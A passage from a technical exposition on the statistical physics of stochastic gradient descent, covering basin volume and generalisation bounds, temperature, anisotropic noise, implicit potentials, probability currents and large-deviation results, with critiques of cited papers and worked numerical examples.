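This is the earlier basin formula at T = 1/N, divided by T. For two basins with equal training loss, the difference is (λ₁ − λ₂) log N. At N = 50,000, a λ lower by 10 multiplies the posterior probability by about e¹⁰⁸. A difference in loss is multiplied by N, however, so with enough data even a small one outweighs a difference in λ. *Math for AI safety* points out that the theory is exact for Bayesian learning and does not apply directly to SGD. Cullen and colleagues likewise treat which basin is most probable under the posterior and when SGD moves there as separate questions.

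### From volume to generalisation

One argument for wide basins is that their weights tolerate coarser rounding, so fewer bits are enough to specify the network. A network with a shorter description can store fewer chance features of its training data. In the two-basin example, the wide basin saves log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits in each of ten directions, or 33 bits in total.

PAC-Bayesian theory turns this idea into bounds on test error. The bounds depend on the KL divergence between the distribution over weights after training and a prior fixed before seeing the data. If this divergence is small relative to the number of examples, training and test errors are likely to be close. A distribution spread over a large share of the prior's probability mass has a small KL divergence, so volume does help tighten the bounds, as long as it is measured under the prior.

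Maurer, Mirzaei and Pontil (2025), in *Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime*, apply the theory to a network drawn from a Gibbs distribution defined relative to a prior. If its training error is zero, then with probability at least 1 − δ its test error is at most

2(A + log(2√N/δ))/N.

A is the logarithm of the ratio of the Gibbs density to the prior density at that network. With 2,000 examples and 95% confidence, A = 200 gives a bound of 21%, while A = 1,000 gives a bound above 100%, which is useless.

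Maurer and colleagues show that A equals the area under the curve of mean training error against inverse temperature, from zero to 1/T. If the error falls quickly while the temperature is high, weights with low error are common under the prior and A is small. With random labels, the error can also reach zero at a low temperature, but it falls more slowly. This makes A larger, so the bound can distinguish memorisation from learning real structure.

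### The temperature bound

*Temperature is All You Need for Generalization in Langevin Dynamics* bounds the generalisation gap, which is test error minus training error, using temperature directly. Suppose the prior P is also the distribution of the initial weights, and define free energy as expected loss plus T KL(ρ‖P). At the start, ρ equals P and the free energy is just the expected initial loss, L̄₀. Free energy cannot rise afterwards, so at any later time

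KL(ρ‖P) ≤ L̄₀/T,

provided the loss is non-negative. A PAC-Bayesian bound then gives

average gap ≤ √((L̄₀/T + log(1/δ))/(2N)),

with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training data. The average is over the random noise in training.

For a two-class problem with 50,000 examples, an initial loss of 0.69 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.08 at T = 0.001 and 0.26 at T = 0.0001. At T = 0.00001 it is 0.83, which is not useful because random guessing already gives an error of 0.5.

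The bound holds throughout training for any number of weights, even if training never comes close to equilibrium. But it assumes Langevin dynamics, the continuous-time model with isotropic noise. It also requires either that the weights start uniformly distributed in a box they cannot leave, or that they start from a Gaussian distribution and training includes a matching amount of weight decay, a pull towards zero.

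A network can have a small gap between training and test error and still perform poorly. The bound is the same for random labels, on which every two-class network has an expected test error of 0.5. At T = 0.001, the average training error on such labels must therefore stay above about 0.42. The noise limits overfitting by preventing the network from fitting the data closely, whether or not it finds a basin that generalises. The paper therefore does not claim that more noise improves test error.

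### Do wide basins generalise better?

Experiments give the volume argument some support. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimate the probability that random initial weights land in a neighbourhood of a trained network where behaviour is similar, and find that these neighbourhoods are smaller for overfitted networks. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimate a probability of one in 10 to the power of 360 million. At this scale, changing the exponent by one part in a million changes the volume by a factor of 10³⁶⁰.

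Scherlis and Belrose doubt that real training draws samples from the Bayesian posterior. They endorse the weaker hypothesis that the probability of ending in a low-loss region is proportional to its volume under the prior. Under this hypothesis, the number of basins matters as well as their widths. In the two-basin example at T = 0.001, about 450,000 copies of the narrow basin would together hold as much probability as the wide one.

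Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, found an exception to the rule that wider minima generalise better. They trained networks on different amounts of MNIST data and measured the volume of the basin around each solution, using the training loss on a small part of the data. Networks trained on only that part had the largest basins and generalised worst. Networks trained on more data also fitted that part, but they had smaller basins and generalised much better. Adding wrongly labelled examples to the training data instead usually made the basins smaller too, but those networks generalised badly.

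A small basin can therefore contain a network that generalises very well or very badly. Without the extra data, a preference for large basins avoids both. More data changes the loss so that the networks that generalise best occupy relatively large basins.

The choice of measure can also change which minimum counts as flatter. Networks that learn modular arithmetic sometimes fit the training data early and generalise only much later, a pattern called grokking. Fan and colleagues describe this as a steady move from a flat minimum to a sharp one, while Cullen and colleagues describe it as a move to a basin with a smaller λ. They studied different networks, but both descriptions could be true of the same one, because Fan and colleagues measure volume at a fixed loss threshold, and that volume depends on the constant c as well as on λ. For example, a volume of 0.001 ε^(1/4) has a smaller exponent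 than a volume of ε^(1/2), but it is the smaller volume until ε falls below 10⁻¹².

### The choice of coordinates

Entropy depends on the choice of coordinates, which is a problem here because a network's predictions do not. In the two-basin example, we can introduce new coordinates u that equal 10w in the ten directions near the narrow basin, equal w near the wide one, and change smoothly in between. Each network's predictions and loss stay the same, but the curvature in the narrow basin falls from 100 to 1, so the two basins now have equal volumes.

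Rewriting an existing distribution in terms of u leaves the probability of each basin unchanged, but training with isotropic noise in u leads to a different distribution. At T = 0.001, training in u favours the formerly narrow basin by 22,000 to 1, whereas training in w favoured the other basin by 450,000 to 1. A uniform prior has the same problem, because a prior that is uniform in w is not uniform in u. Which networks the entropy term favours therefore depends on the parametrisation.

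ReLU networks show a related problem within a single set of coordinates. In a network with output a·max(0, bx), where a and b are positive, multiplying b by a positive constant and dividing a by the same constant leaves the output unchanged. For one example with x = 1 and target 1, the loss is (ab − 1)²/2, and the largest curvature at a minimum is a² + b². This is 2 at a = b = 1 but about 100 at a = 10 and b = 0.1. Both choices give the same predictions, so preferring the flatter one cannot by itself improve generalisation.

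Zhang and colleagues argue that their entropy avoids this criticism because it uses the determinant of the Hessian, but their argument works only for changes of coordinates that preserve volume. Changing from w to 10w, for example, divides the determinant by 100 for each direction. Near a minimum, a smooth change of coordinates with a smooth inverse multiplies small volumes by factors between two positive constants, so it can change c but not the exponent λ.

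### One network instead of a distribution

Users usually keep one network, and a single point in weight space has no useful entropy, because a distribution's entropy falls to minus infinity as it shrinks to a point. The entropy term can still affect which network they keep, because it favours basins with more volume. In the two-basin example at T = 0.001, a single draw from the Gibbs distribution lands in the wide basin with probability 99.9998%.

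However, practitioners often lower the learning rate before they stop training. In the example, cutting η from 0.002 to 0.0002 at a batch size of 1 lowers the temperature to 0.0001, where the equilibrium distribution lies almost entirely in the narrow basin. SGD then ends in the wide basin only if it doesn't cross the barrier between the basins in the remaining time. This is plausible because the time to leave a basin typically grows exponentially with the height of the barrier, as Mandt and colleagues note.

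But the explanation holds only if training approaches equilibrium at the higher temperature and not at the lower one. In that case, the regularisation comes from an earlier stage of training, and free energy at the final temperature does not describe the result.

### Similar terms for different effects

*Entropy-SGD* (2016) introduces an algorithm that searches for flat regions explicitly. It uses local entropy, which for a weight vector w is

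log ∫ exp(−L(w′) − γ|w − w′|²/2) dw′.

The constant γ > 0 sets how strongly the integral concentrates on weights near w. Local entropy is high when many nearby weights have low loss. In the two-basin example with γ = 1, it is about 20 higher at the bottom of the wide basin than at the bottom of the narrow one. Unlike S(ρ), local entropy has a value for each weight vector, and the algorithm is designed to increase it. If Entropy-SGD succeeded, that would therefore support seeking flat regions, but it would not show that ordinary SGD does so.

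Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamics*, use "entropy" for a quantity that training reduces. They look for a loss on which many tiny gradient steps would reproduce one ordinary SGD step. To first order in η, and apart from weight decay, the resulting "entropic loss" is

L(w) + (η/4) E|g(w)|²,

where g is the mini-batch gradient and E is the average over mini-batches. This is the same kind of modified loss that Smith, Dherin and colleagues proposed. Since g has mean ∇L and covariance D/B, the added term equals

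(η/4)|∇L|² + (T/2) tr D,

where tr D is the sum of the diagonal entries of D. If D is the identity everywhere, tr D is constant and the gradient vanishes at every minimum, so the penalty does not distinguish between the two basins. The entropy in the Gibbs argument still does. The entropic loss penalises large or noisy gradients, while the free energy favours a spread-out distribution.

In *Variational Deep Learning via Implicit Regularization*, Wenger, Coker and colleagues (2025) train the mean and covariance of a Gaussian distribution over weights by minimising only the expected loss. They study linear models with more weights than training examples. For regression, they prove that if SGD starts from a Gaussian prior and converges to a minimiser of the expected loss, that minimiser is the one closest to the prior in Wasserstein distance. For classification, they prove a related result for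 gradient descent, which holds after the mean is rescaled.

A model with two weights shows how this differs from maximising entropy. Suppose the weights have independent Gaussian priors with mean 0 and variance 1, and the only training example requires w₁ = 1. Training moves the mean of w₁ to 1 and shrinks its variance to zero, but leaves the distribution of w₂ unchanged. The squared Wasserstein distance from the prior is 2, with 1 from the shift in the mean and 1 from the lost standard deviation. The resulting distribution has an entropy of minus infinity and an infinite KL divergence from the prior. Full-batch gradient descent selects the same distribution, so this form of implicit regularisation does not depend on mini-batch noise.

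## What real mini-batch noise does to the minimised quantity

The Gibbs distribution minimises expected loss minus T times entropy, but the argument that SGD reaches it needs isotropic noise. Chaudhari and Soatto extended the result to a general diffusion matrix D(w) by letting the stationary distribution define the function that replaces the loss. They assume that the continuous model has exactly one stationary density, ρₛ, and define the implicit potential as

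Φ(w) = −T log ρₛ(w),

up to an additive constant. Then ρₛ is proportional to exp(−Φ/T), which makes it a Gibbs distribution for Φ instead of L.

### The theorem

With isotropic noise, drift and noise cancel at every point once the distribution is stationary. With other noise, some movement can remain. Its velocity is

j(w) = −∇L + D∇Φ − T ∇·D,

where ∇·D is the vector with entries Σⱼ ∂ⱼDᵢⱼ. Chaudhari and Soatto interpret j as the part of the gradient that D and Φ cannot account for. Their second assumption is that j has zero divergence, ∇·j = 0, so a region of weight space that moves with j keeps its volume.

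Under these assumptions, the free energy

F(ρ) = ∫ Φ(w)ρ(w) dw − T S(ρ)

falls throughout training and reaches its minimum at ρₛ. A lemma adds that Φ equals L if and only if D is a constant multiple of the identity. (If the multiple is c, Φ is actually L/c.)

The "only if" half has an exception at any single temperature. For one weight and D = 1 + exp(L/T), the density ρ = exp(−L/T)/Z is still stationary, because the noise moves probability at a rate that depends on the slope of Dρ, and Dρ differs from ρ only by a constant. The exception matters little in practice, because this D would have to change with T, whereas the diffusion matrix of SGD does not depend on η or B.

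When Φ differs from L, the most probable weights need not be minima of the loss. For one weight with j = 0, the density peaks where L′ = −T D′, slightly to the less noisy side of the minimum. If L = w²/2 and D = 1 + (w − 1)², the peak at T = 0.005 is at w = 0.0099. Chaudhari and Soatto expect such shifts to be large in practice, but in this example the shift is only a tenth of the standard deviation. As T falls, the shift shrinks in proportion to T, while the standard deviation shrinks as √T.

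### How much of the theorem is specific to SGD

Much of the theorem holds for any positive density p. If we define the potential as −T log p, the expected potential under ρ minus T times the entropy of ρ equals T KL(ρ‖p), so p is the unique minimiser. This works for the output density of any training algorithm.

The steady fall of F is just as general, because the KL divergence from the stationary distribution never rises in a Markov process, meaning one whose next state depends only on its current state. SGD with independent batches is such a process even without the continuous approximation. Nor does the result need the zero-divergence assumption. With r = ρ/ρₛ, the contribution of j to dF/dt is

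T ∫ ρₛ j·∇r dw = −T ∫ r ∇·(ρₛ j) dw,

and ∇·(ρₛ j) is zero simply because ρₛ is stationary.

Even the factor T is a convention. Multiplying both Φ and the coefficient of the entropy by 1,000 leaves the minimiser ρₛ unchanged. So the claim that a higher temperature strengthens the entropy term is meaningful only if Φ stays the same when T changes. Chaudhari and Soatto claim that it does, because Φ depends only on the architecture and the dataset. Their advice not to let η/(2B) become small relies on this claim.

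### Φ changes with the temperature

A regression problem with one weight shows that the claim is false in general. The model predicts xw for an input x, and the loss on an example with target y is (xw − y)²/2. Half the examples have x = 0. The other half have x = √2, with targets +1 and −1 equally often. Up to a constant, the average loss is L = w²/2, and the variance of the single-example gradient is D = 1 + w². The variance grows with |w| because the average gradients of the two halves, 0 and 2w, move further apart.

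With one weight, the stationary density has no flow, so

wρ + T d/dw[(1 + w²)ρ] = 0.

The solution is proportional to (1 + w²) to the power −1 − 1/(2T), which gives

Φ = (1/2 + T) log(1 + w²).

Here j = 0, so both assumptions of the theorem hold, yet Φ depends on T. The error is in the proof. Chaudhari and Soatto's general equation for Φ is

∇L = (D + Q)∇Φ − T ∇·(D + Q),

where Q is an antisymmetric matrix, meaning that transposing it reverses its sign. With one weight Q is zero, and the equation gives the Φ above. But the proof computes Φ from a version without the last term, which here gives ½ log(1 + w²). That is correct only in the limit of zero temperature. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Quasi-potential as an implicit regularizer for the loss function*, also allow for Φ to depend on the noise strength.

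At T = 0.005, the extra term changes Φ by 1%, but it matters far more where the loss is flat. Along a one-dimensional valley of constant loss, Dρ must be constant for a stationary density with no flow. So ρₛ is proportional to 1/D and Φ = T log D, which makes all of Φ proportional to T. If D is 1 along one half of the valley and 4 along the other, the weights spend 80% of their time in the half where D is 1. Isotropic noise would divide the time equally, as the volume argument requires.

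This tendency can make the learning rate a poor guide to how much the weights fluctuate. In *Thermodynamic Irreversibility of Training Algorithms*, Ziyin, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained a two-layer transformer to reverse sequences of 16 tokens, with 5% of the target tokens corrupted. They used Adam, a variant of SGD that adapts the step size for each weight. After 1,000 steps they raised or lowered the learning rate fivefold. The higher rate led to smaller fluctuations in the updates, whereas in a linear model it led to larger ones. They attribute this difference to the linear model having only one minimum, while the transformer can move to solutions with less noisy gradients. The experiment shows that changing η can also change the noise through w, although the run is too short to provide evidence about a stationary distribution.

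Φ also depends on how SGD draws its batches. In *Machine learning in and out of equilibrium*, Adhikari, Kabakçıoğlu and colleagues (2023) compared independent batches with the usual practice of using every example once per epoch. In both of their small networks, the variances of the weights at the end of each epoch were almost four orders of magnitude lower with the usual practice, at the same learning rate and batch size. Most of the noise cancels over an epoch because every example contributes exactly once. Chaudhari and Soatto's correction factor of 1 − B/N accounts for repeated examples within a batch but not for this dependence between batches.

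### Power-law tails

In the regression example, the density far from the origin falls as |w| to the power −2 − 1/T, much more slowly than the Gaussian Gibbs density for the same loss. The exponent is −202 at T = 0.005, so large weights are still extremely rare, but it is −6 at T = 0.25. The variance is T/(1 − T), compared with T under the Gibbs density, and becomes infinite at T = 1. These differences arise because the noise is multiplicative, meaning that it grows with the weight, so one large fluctuation makes another more likely.

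For actual SGD, the tails depend on the learning rate as well as on T. If η is at most 0.5, a run on this dataset that starts between −0.71 and 0.71 never leaves that interval, so the power law is an artefact of the continuous model. At η = 1.2 and B = 2, however, a quarter of the batches multiply the weight by −1.4 before adding a bounded term. The other batches shrink it or leave it unchanged, and a stationary distribution exists. The probability that |w| exceeds a large value z then falls roughly as z to the power −3.3. The continuous model at the same temperature, T = 0.3, gives an exponent of −4.3 and so underestimates the chance of very large weights.

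Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2024), in *What Is the Long-Run Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent?*, cite several proofs that discrete SGD has power-law tails under broad conditions. They note that these results describe weights very far from the origin and do not show which minima SGD is more likely to be near.

### The noise in small networks

If D is constant and the loss is quadratic, Φ does not depend on T. Chaudhari and Soatto argue that D is nearly constant in deep networks, though far from isotropic. They computed the full matrix D for small networks with components such as convolutions, dropout and batch normalisation. One network, with 13,338 weights, classified handwritten digits from MNIST, and another, with 26,982 weights, classified photographs from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They also used a small fully connected network on shrunken MNIST images.

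The rank of D, the number of directions with any noise, was between 0.3% and 2% of the number of weights. For the largest network, 2% would be about 540 directions. The variances also differed widely among the noisy directions.

These ranks depend on a numerical cut-off. Chaudhari and Soatto treated an eigenvalue as zero if it was below the largest eigenvalue times the number of weights times machine precision. In single precision, any variance below about 0.3% of the largest would count as zero. The result therefore shows that most of the noise is in a few directions, but not that the others have none. If they had none, the assumption of a unique stationary density would be in doubt.

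The evidence that D is constant is weaker. The eigenvalues looked almost the same after 20%, 40% and 100% of training. But two matrices with the same eigenvalues can correspond to noise in entirely different directions, and three points on one training path are little evidence about D elsewhere.

### Two curvatures and three kinds of noise

A quadratic loss with two weights shows what anisotropic noise does to the volume argument. Let

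L = ½(w₁² + 100w₂²),

so the curvatures are 1 and 100. If the noise in the two directions is independent, with constant variances D₁ and D₂, the stationary variance in direction i is T Dᵢ/hᵢ.

| Diffusion matrix | Variance of w₁ | Variance of w₂ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | T | T/100 | 100 to 1 |
| H | T | T | 1 to 1 |
| H² | T | 100T | 1 to 100 |

With isotropic noise, the weights spread further in the flat direction than in the steep one. With noise proportional to the Hessian H, they spread equally in both directions, and Φ is |w|²/2, which does not depend on the curvatures. With noise proportional to H², they spread further in the steep direction.

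Noise proportional to the Hessian is a common model of training near a minimum. In *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD*, Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2021) tested its prediction by continuing to train ResNet-18, an image classifier pretrained on ImageNet. They tracked the weights along two Hessian eigenvectors whose curvatures differed by a factor of about six. The weights spread about equally in both directions, whereas isotropic noise would have made the variance six times as large in the flatter one. The comparison is visual and covers only one plane in weight space, but it favours Hessian-proportional noise (the second row of the table) over isotropic noise (the first).

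Adhikari and colleagues discuss earlier findings that the variance is larger in steeper directions, as in the third row. They reproduce this pattern by evaluating each gradient at a randomly displaced point. The displacement changes the gradient more in steep directions, which makes the noise covariance proportional to H².

Hessian-shaped noise also keeps SGD from maximising entropy among distributions with the same expected loss. For any constant D on a quadratic loss, the expected excess loss is (T/2) tr D. If we scale down the Hessian-shaped noise until tr D is 2, as it is for the identity, both distributions have an expected excess loss of T. The entropy with Hessian-shaped noise is still about 1.6 lower, so SGD is well short of the maximum even with only two weights.

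The formula (T/2) tr D also helps explain why real networks can reach a low loss. If only 1% of the directions in the earlier million-weight example had noise, the excess loss would be 5 instead of 500.

SGD can still prefer flat minima, but because the noise there is too weak to drive the weights out, rather than because flat basins are wider. Consider one weight and two basins with curvatures 1 and 4. Both have zero loss at the bottom, the barrier between them has a loss of 0.02, and T is 0.001. With isotropic noise, the flatter basin holds twice as much probability because it is twice as wide. If D instead equals the curvature in each basin, the spread around each minimum is the same, yet the flatter basin holds about 13 million times as much probability. The barrier measured in Φ is its height in L divided by D, so it is 0.02 from the flat side and only 0.005 from the sharp side.

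In their review, *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, Huang and Deng (2026) describe flat minima as high-entropy basins. They also note that SGD noise destabilises sharp minima because it is strongest in steep directions. Since this effect also favours flat minima, as does the instability of sharp basins at high learning rates, the flatness of the minima SGD finds is weak evidence for the entropy explanation.

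### Probability currents

A density can stay constant while probability keeps flowing, just as the water in a stirred cup can circulate without changing its level. The flow ρₛ j is called the probability current. If it is zero everywhere, the process satisfies detailed balance, meaning that at stationarity each movement is as likely as its reverse. Ohzeki stresses that stationarity requires only that the current have zero divergence, so many currents are compatible with the same density. Φ alone therefore does not determine how the weights move.

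Currents arise easily when the noise in different weights is correlated. In the two-curvature example, suppose each weight has noise of variance 1, with a correlation of 0.5. A typical push moves both weights up or both down. The loss is steep in w₂, so w₂ quickly returns to zero, and w₁ follows slowly. The path goes out along the diagonal and comes back along the w₁-axis, so it runs clockwise whether the push was up or down. On average, it sweeps out a clockwise area of 0.49T per unit of time.

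Anisotropic noise does not always produce a current j. *Revisiting the Characteristics of Stochastic Gradient Noise and Dynamics* (2021) concludes that SGD in general breaks detailed balance, and Chaudhari and Soatto make the stronger claim that j is nonzero whenever the noise is anisotropic. But j is zero in all three rows of the table, because the noise and the curvature share principal directions. It is also zero in the regression example with D = 1 + w².

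One way to measure a current is to divide the space into small cells. *Experimental metrics for detection of detailed balance violation* (2018) describes adding up the displacements that a long path makes inside a cell and dividing by the total time. The average result is the current integrated over that cell. A network has far too many weights for such a grid, so Adhikari and colleagues measured the signed area that the path sweeps out in the plane of each pair of weights. They count anticlockwise area as positive and clockwise area as negative. Without a current the average is zero, while with one the total usually grows steadily with time. For a quadratic loss with constant noise, the expected area per step is the corresponding entry of

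C = (η/2)(HΣ − ΣH),

where Σ is the stationary covariance of the weights.

Simulations of 10 to 100 million steps tested this prediction on two models. One was a network with seven weights that fitted a bell-shaped curve to 200 noisy points. The other was a linear classifier with 490 weights, trained on shrunken MNIST images. In both, the measured areas were nonzero and close to the predictions.

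They also measured irreversibility directly. For a short stretch of training, let σ be the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of the same stretch in reverse. The average of σ was positive, as it should be when a current is present. The average of exp(−σ) should be exactly 1 in theory, and the measured values were within 0.02% of 1 for the regression network and within 2% for the classifier. This is good evidence for currents in small models that stay near one minimum, but it doesn't show whether currents affect large networks much.

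Kunin and colleagues plotted the position of ResNet-18's weights along a Hessian eigenvector against their velocity and saw noisy clockwise loops. They trained with momentum, which carries part of each update over to the next. Any object with inertia on a spring traces such loops, even with isotropic noise. In their model the current disappears when we average over velocity, so these loops are not evidence of a current among the weights themselves.

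### Do the weights move in closed loops?

Chaudhari and Soatto conclude from ∇·j = 0 that the most likely paths of SGD are closed loops, which they call limit cycles. This is plausible in two dimensions because their assumptions make j perpendicular to ∇Φ. A path that follows j therefore stays on a contour line of Φ, and the contour lines around a minimum are closed.

In more than two dimensions, preserving volume does not guarantee a closed path. With four weights, j might rotate the first pair at rate 1 and the second pair at rate √2. The two rotations never complete a whole number of turns at the same time, so the path never closes. Kunin and colleagues make this objection and expect the paths in real networks to fill surfaces. The term "limit cycle" is also misleading, since it usually means a loop that attracts nearby paths. Zero divergence rules this out because attraction shrinks volumes.

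Chaudhari and Soatto illustrate limit cycles with a two-dimensional example in which the paths circle a saddle point. They construct it by adding a rotating force to the gradient of a chosen Φ and using isotropic noise. But no loss function has the resulting field as its gradient, so the example does not describe SGD on any loss. The example's j also has nonzero divergence.

For experimental evidence, they trained a network with 16 hidden units for 100,000 epochs on 30,000 shrunken MNIST images from five classes, saving the weights after each epoch. They discarded the first 1,000 epochs and kept the learning rate at 0.001 afterwards. They then used a Fourier transform to split the changes between successive snapshots into frequencies. The spectrum had extra power at low frequencies, whereas independent random steps would have given a flat spectrum. The weights were also correlated over long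 periods, and the gradient over the full dataset remained large. They take all three results as signs of j.

All of these findings could arise without a current. With isotropic noise and no current, weights along a direction of curvature h stay correlated for about 1/(ηh) steps. At η = 0.001 and h = 0.001, this is a million steps, or over 3,000 epochs at a batch size of 100. The gradient does not vanish either, since its mean square on a quadratic loss is T times the sum of the curvatures. Slow drift could produce the extra power at low frequencies, which had no sharp peaks. The gradient fell by a factor of about three during the run, which suggests the network may still have been drifting. Measuring signed areas would have tested for a current more directly.

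### The quasi-potential

Φ has no general formula in terms of L and D, but it is easier to describe when the noise is weak. Hu and colleagues study the limit in which training time goes to infinity first and the noise then goes to zero. Let V be the limit of Φ, shifted so that its minimum is zero. They call 2V the quasi-potential, and the factor of 2 arises because they use η/B as the noise strength.

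V measures how hard it is for noise to carry the weights somewhere. For small T, the probability that the weights closely follow a given path is roughly exp(−cost/T), where

cost = ¼ ∫ (ẇ + ∇L)ᵀ D⁻¹ (ẇ + ∇L) dt

and ẇ is the velocity along the path. Following the negative gradient costs nothing. Moving against it costs more where the noise in that direction is weak. If the loss has a single minimum, V(w) is the lowest cost of any path from the minimum to w.

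Hu and colleagues show that V then satisfies

∇VᵀD∇V = ∇L·∇V.

If D is the identity, V = L solves this equation. For the regression example, the equation gives ½ log(1 + w²), which is the limit of the exact Φ.

The lowest value of V on the edge of a region determines how long the weights take to leave it. Hu and colleagues use the loss w₁² + w₂² inside a circle of radius 1, with noise variances μ and 2 − μ, so the total noise is the same for every μ. The potential is

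V = w₁²/μ + w₂²/(2 − μ).

For isotropic noise (μ = 1), V is 1 everywhere on the circle. For μ = 1.5, the lowest value of V on the circle is 2/3, in the noisier direction. The escape time grows as exp(V/T), where V is the lowest value on the circle, so at T = 0.05 the anisotropic noise shortens the escape time by a factor of about 800, ignoring factors that do not grow exponentially as T falls.

A second example has two such basins, equal in depth and curvature, on a flat surface that is bounded so that a stationary density exists. The basins differ only in the shape of the noise, with μ = 1.2 in the first and μ = 1.8 in the second. The weights leave the second more easily. At T = 0.05, SGD therefore spends about 260 times as long in the first, even though the two minima have the same loss and volume.

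This form of implicit regularisation persists as the temperature goes to zero, but the entropy effect does not. In the earlier example with ten differing directions, the wide basin had 10¹⁰ times the volume of the narrow one at every temperature. A difference in V changes the probability by a factor of exp(difference/T), which outweighs any fixed ratio of volumes once T is small enough. V depends on the loss and the shape of the noise along the path out of a basin, not on the volume at the bottom.

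### Large deviations for discrete SGD

The quasi-potential of Hu and colleagues still relies on the continuous model. That model's error bounds cover only a fixed period, but the time to cross between basins grows exponentially as η falls. Azizian and colleagues avoid this problem by analysing SGD's discrete updates with large deviations theory, which estimates the probabilities of rare events such as a long climb up the loss surface.

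The points where ∇L = 0 are grouped into connected components, such as a single minimum or a valley of minima. For each pair of components i and j, Bᵢⱼ is the cost of the cheapest path from i to j. Each component i also has an energy Eᵢ, defined as the smallest total cost of a set of transitions that leads from every other component to i, with exactly one transition out of each of the others. With only two components, E₁ = B₂₁ and E₂ = B₁₂, so the component with lower energy is the one that is easier to reach than to leave.

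For small η, the long-run probability of finding the weights near component i is approximately proportional to

exp(−Eᵢ/η).

The theorem allows an error in Eᵢ that can be made arbitrarily small by reducing η. Azizian and colleagues also prove that SGD is rarely far from points of zero gradient, and that for every saddle point or local maximum, some local minimum is exponentially more likely. Under these conditions, SGD cannot settle around saddle points at small learning rates, although Chaudhari and Soatto suggested that it might.

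For isotropic Gaussian noise of variance σ² per direction, the energy is 2Lᵢ/σ², where Lᵢ is the loss at component i. Setting σ² = 1/B gives a probability proportional to exp(−Lᵢ/T), which agrees with the Gibbs distribution. For other noise, the component with the lowest energy need not contain the global minimum of the loss.

Azizian and colleagues show how this can happen if the noise is proportional to both the loss and the Hessian, a model based on earlier experiments with deep networks. In one dimension with D = hL, where h is the curvature, the effective energy needed to climb from a minimum with loss L₀ to a barrier with loss L₁ is log(L₁/L₀)/h. For a barrier with a loss of 0.1, this energy is 0.046 for a sharp basin with h = 100 and a minimum loss of 0.001, and 2.3 for a flat basin with h = 1 and a minimum loss of 0.01. At low temperatures SGD spends nearly all its time in the flat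 basin, although its minimum loss is ten times as high, because the energy is inversely proportional to curvature but depends only logarithmically on the minimum loss.

The theorem's error term can absorb any fixed ratio between the volumes of two basins, so the theorem neither confirms nor refutes the entropy effect at the temperatures used in practice. The energies are also hard to calculate for a real network, since each requires finding the least-action paths through a space with millions of dimensions.

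The proof also needs a loss that has a Lipschitz gradient and grows without limit far from the origin, and noise in every direction at every w. Noise in every direction ensures that the stationary distribution is unique in many models, but SGD noise does not always act in every direction. *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ziyin, Li and Ueda, 2023) derives the stationary distribution of the continuous model for diagonal linear networks, a simple class without nonlinear activations. It reports broken ergodicity, meaning that the weights' starting point can determine which regions they ever reach.

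## Growth conditions and weights that can drift to infinity

Free energy has a minimum only if the partition function Z is finite. For a ReLU network trained on the data loss alone, Z is infinite at every temperature, because the weights can move arbitrarily far from the origin without increasing the loss. The usual fix is weight decay, which adds a penalty (γ/2)|w|² to the loss. This makes Z finite, but the resulting distribution depends on γ, and for some networks it is useless when γ is small.

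### Three conditions on the loss

Theorems about noisy training usually assume that the loss tends to infinity as the weights grow, that Z is finite, or that the loss is dissipative. A loss is dissipative if there are constants m > 0 and b ≥ 0 such that

w·∇L(w) ≥ m|w|² − b

for all w. Descent then pulls distant weights back towards the origin at least in proportion to their distance. Simple losses show that the three conditions differ:

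| Loss | Tends to infinity | Finite Z | Dissipative |
|---|---|---|---|
| w²/2 | yes | yes | yes |
| √(1 + w²) | yes | yes | no |
| log(1 + log(1 + w²)) | yes | no | no |
| w₁²(1 + w₂²)² | no | yes | no |
| (uv − 1)²/2 | no | no | no |

The double logarithm grows so slowly that Z, the integral of exp(−L/T), is infinite at every temperature. The loss w₁²(1 + w₂²)² is zero along the whole w₂-axis, but the valley around that axis narrows fast enough that Z is finite and equals π√(πT).

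If the loss tends to infinity as the weights grow, it has a minimum, and noiseless descent keeps the weights in the bounded region where the loss is no higher than at the start. Noise can carry the weights out of that region. If the normalising constant Z is finite, a Gibbs density exists, but training may not approach it quickly.

Dissipativity gives much more, as Raginsky, Rakhlin and Telgarsky (2017) show in *Non-Convex Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*. Under noiseless descent, |w|² changes at the rate −2w·∇L, which is at most −2m|w|² + 2b. The weights therefore end up within about √(b/m) of the origin from any starting point, although the loss can have any number of minima inside that ball. Isotropic noise in d directions adds 2Td to the rate, so the mean of |w|² is eventually at most about (b + Td)/m. For L = w²/2, where m = 1 and b = 0, this bound is T, the exact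 variance.

Dissipativity also implies the other two conditions. At distance r from the origin, the radial derivative of the loss is at least mr − b/r. If the loss is non-negative, integrating this bound from r/√3 to r shows that the loss is at least mr²/3 − (b/2) log 3, so Z is finite at every temperature.

If the gradient is also Lipschitz and T is at most m/2, Raginsky and colleagues prove a logarithmic Sobolev inequality, which bounds the KL divergence from the Gibbs density by a constant C times the relative Fisher information. The divergence falls at a rate of T times that information, so it shrinks at least as fast as exp(−Tt/C), though C can be enormous.

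Futami and Fujisawa (2023) use the same two assumptions in *Time-Independent Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGLD*. They study SGD with added isotropic Gaussian noise, and bound the expected gap between test and training loss by a constant times 1/√N, however long training lasts. They are wrong to state that all convex losses are dissipative. The loss √(1 + w²) is convex, but its gradient never exceeds 1 in magnitude, so it is not dissipative.

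### Rescaling symmetry

A network with two weights, u and v, and output uvx already has an infinite Z. For one training example with x = 1 and target 1, the loss is (uv − 1)²/2, which is zero along the curve uv = 1. Portilheiro, Liebana and colleagues (2026) use this loss as their opening example in *Renormalized Entropy from Symmetries*. At fixed v, integrating over u gives

∫ exp(−(uv − 1)²/(2T)) du = √(2πT)/|v|.

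The valley narrows in proportion to 1/|v| as v grows, and the integral of 1/|v| over all v is infinite, so Z diverges, though slowly. If both weights stay between −R and R, Z is about 4√(2πT) log R at low temperature, so raising R from 10 to 100 only doubles it.

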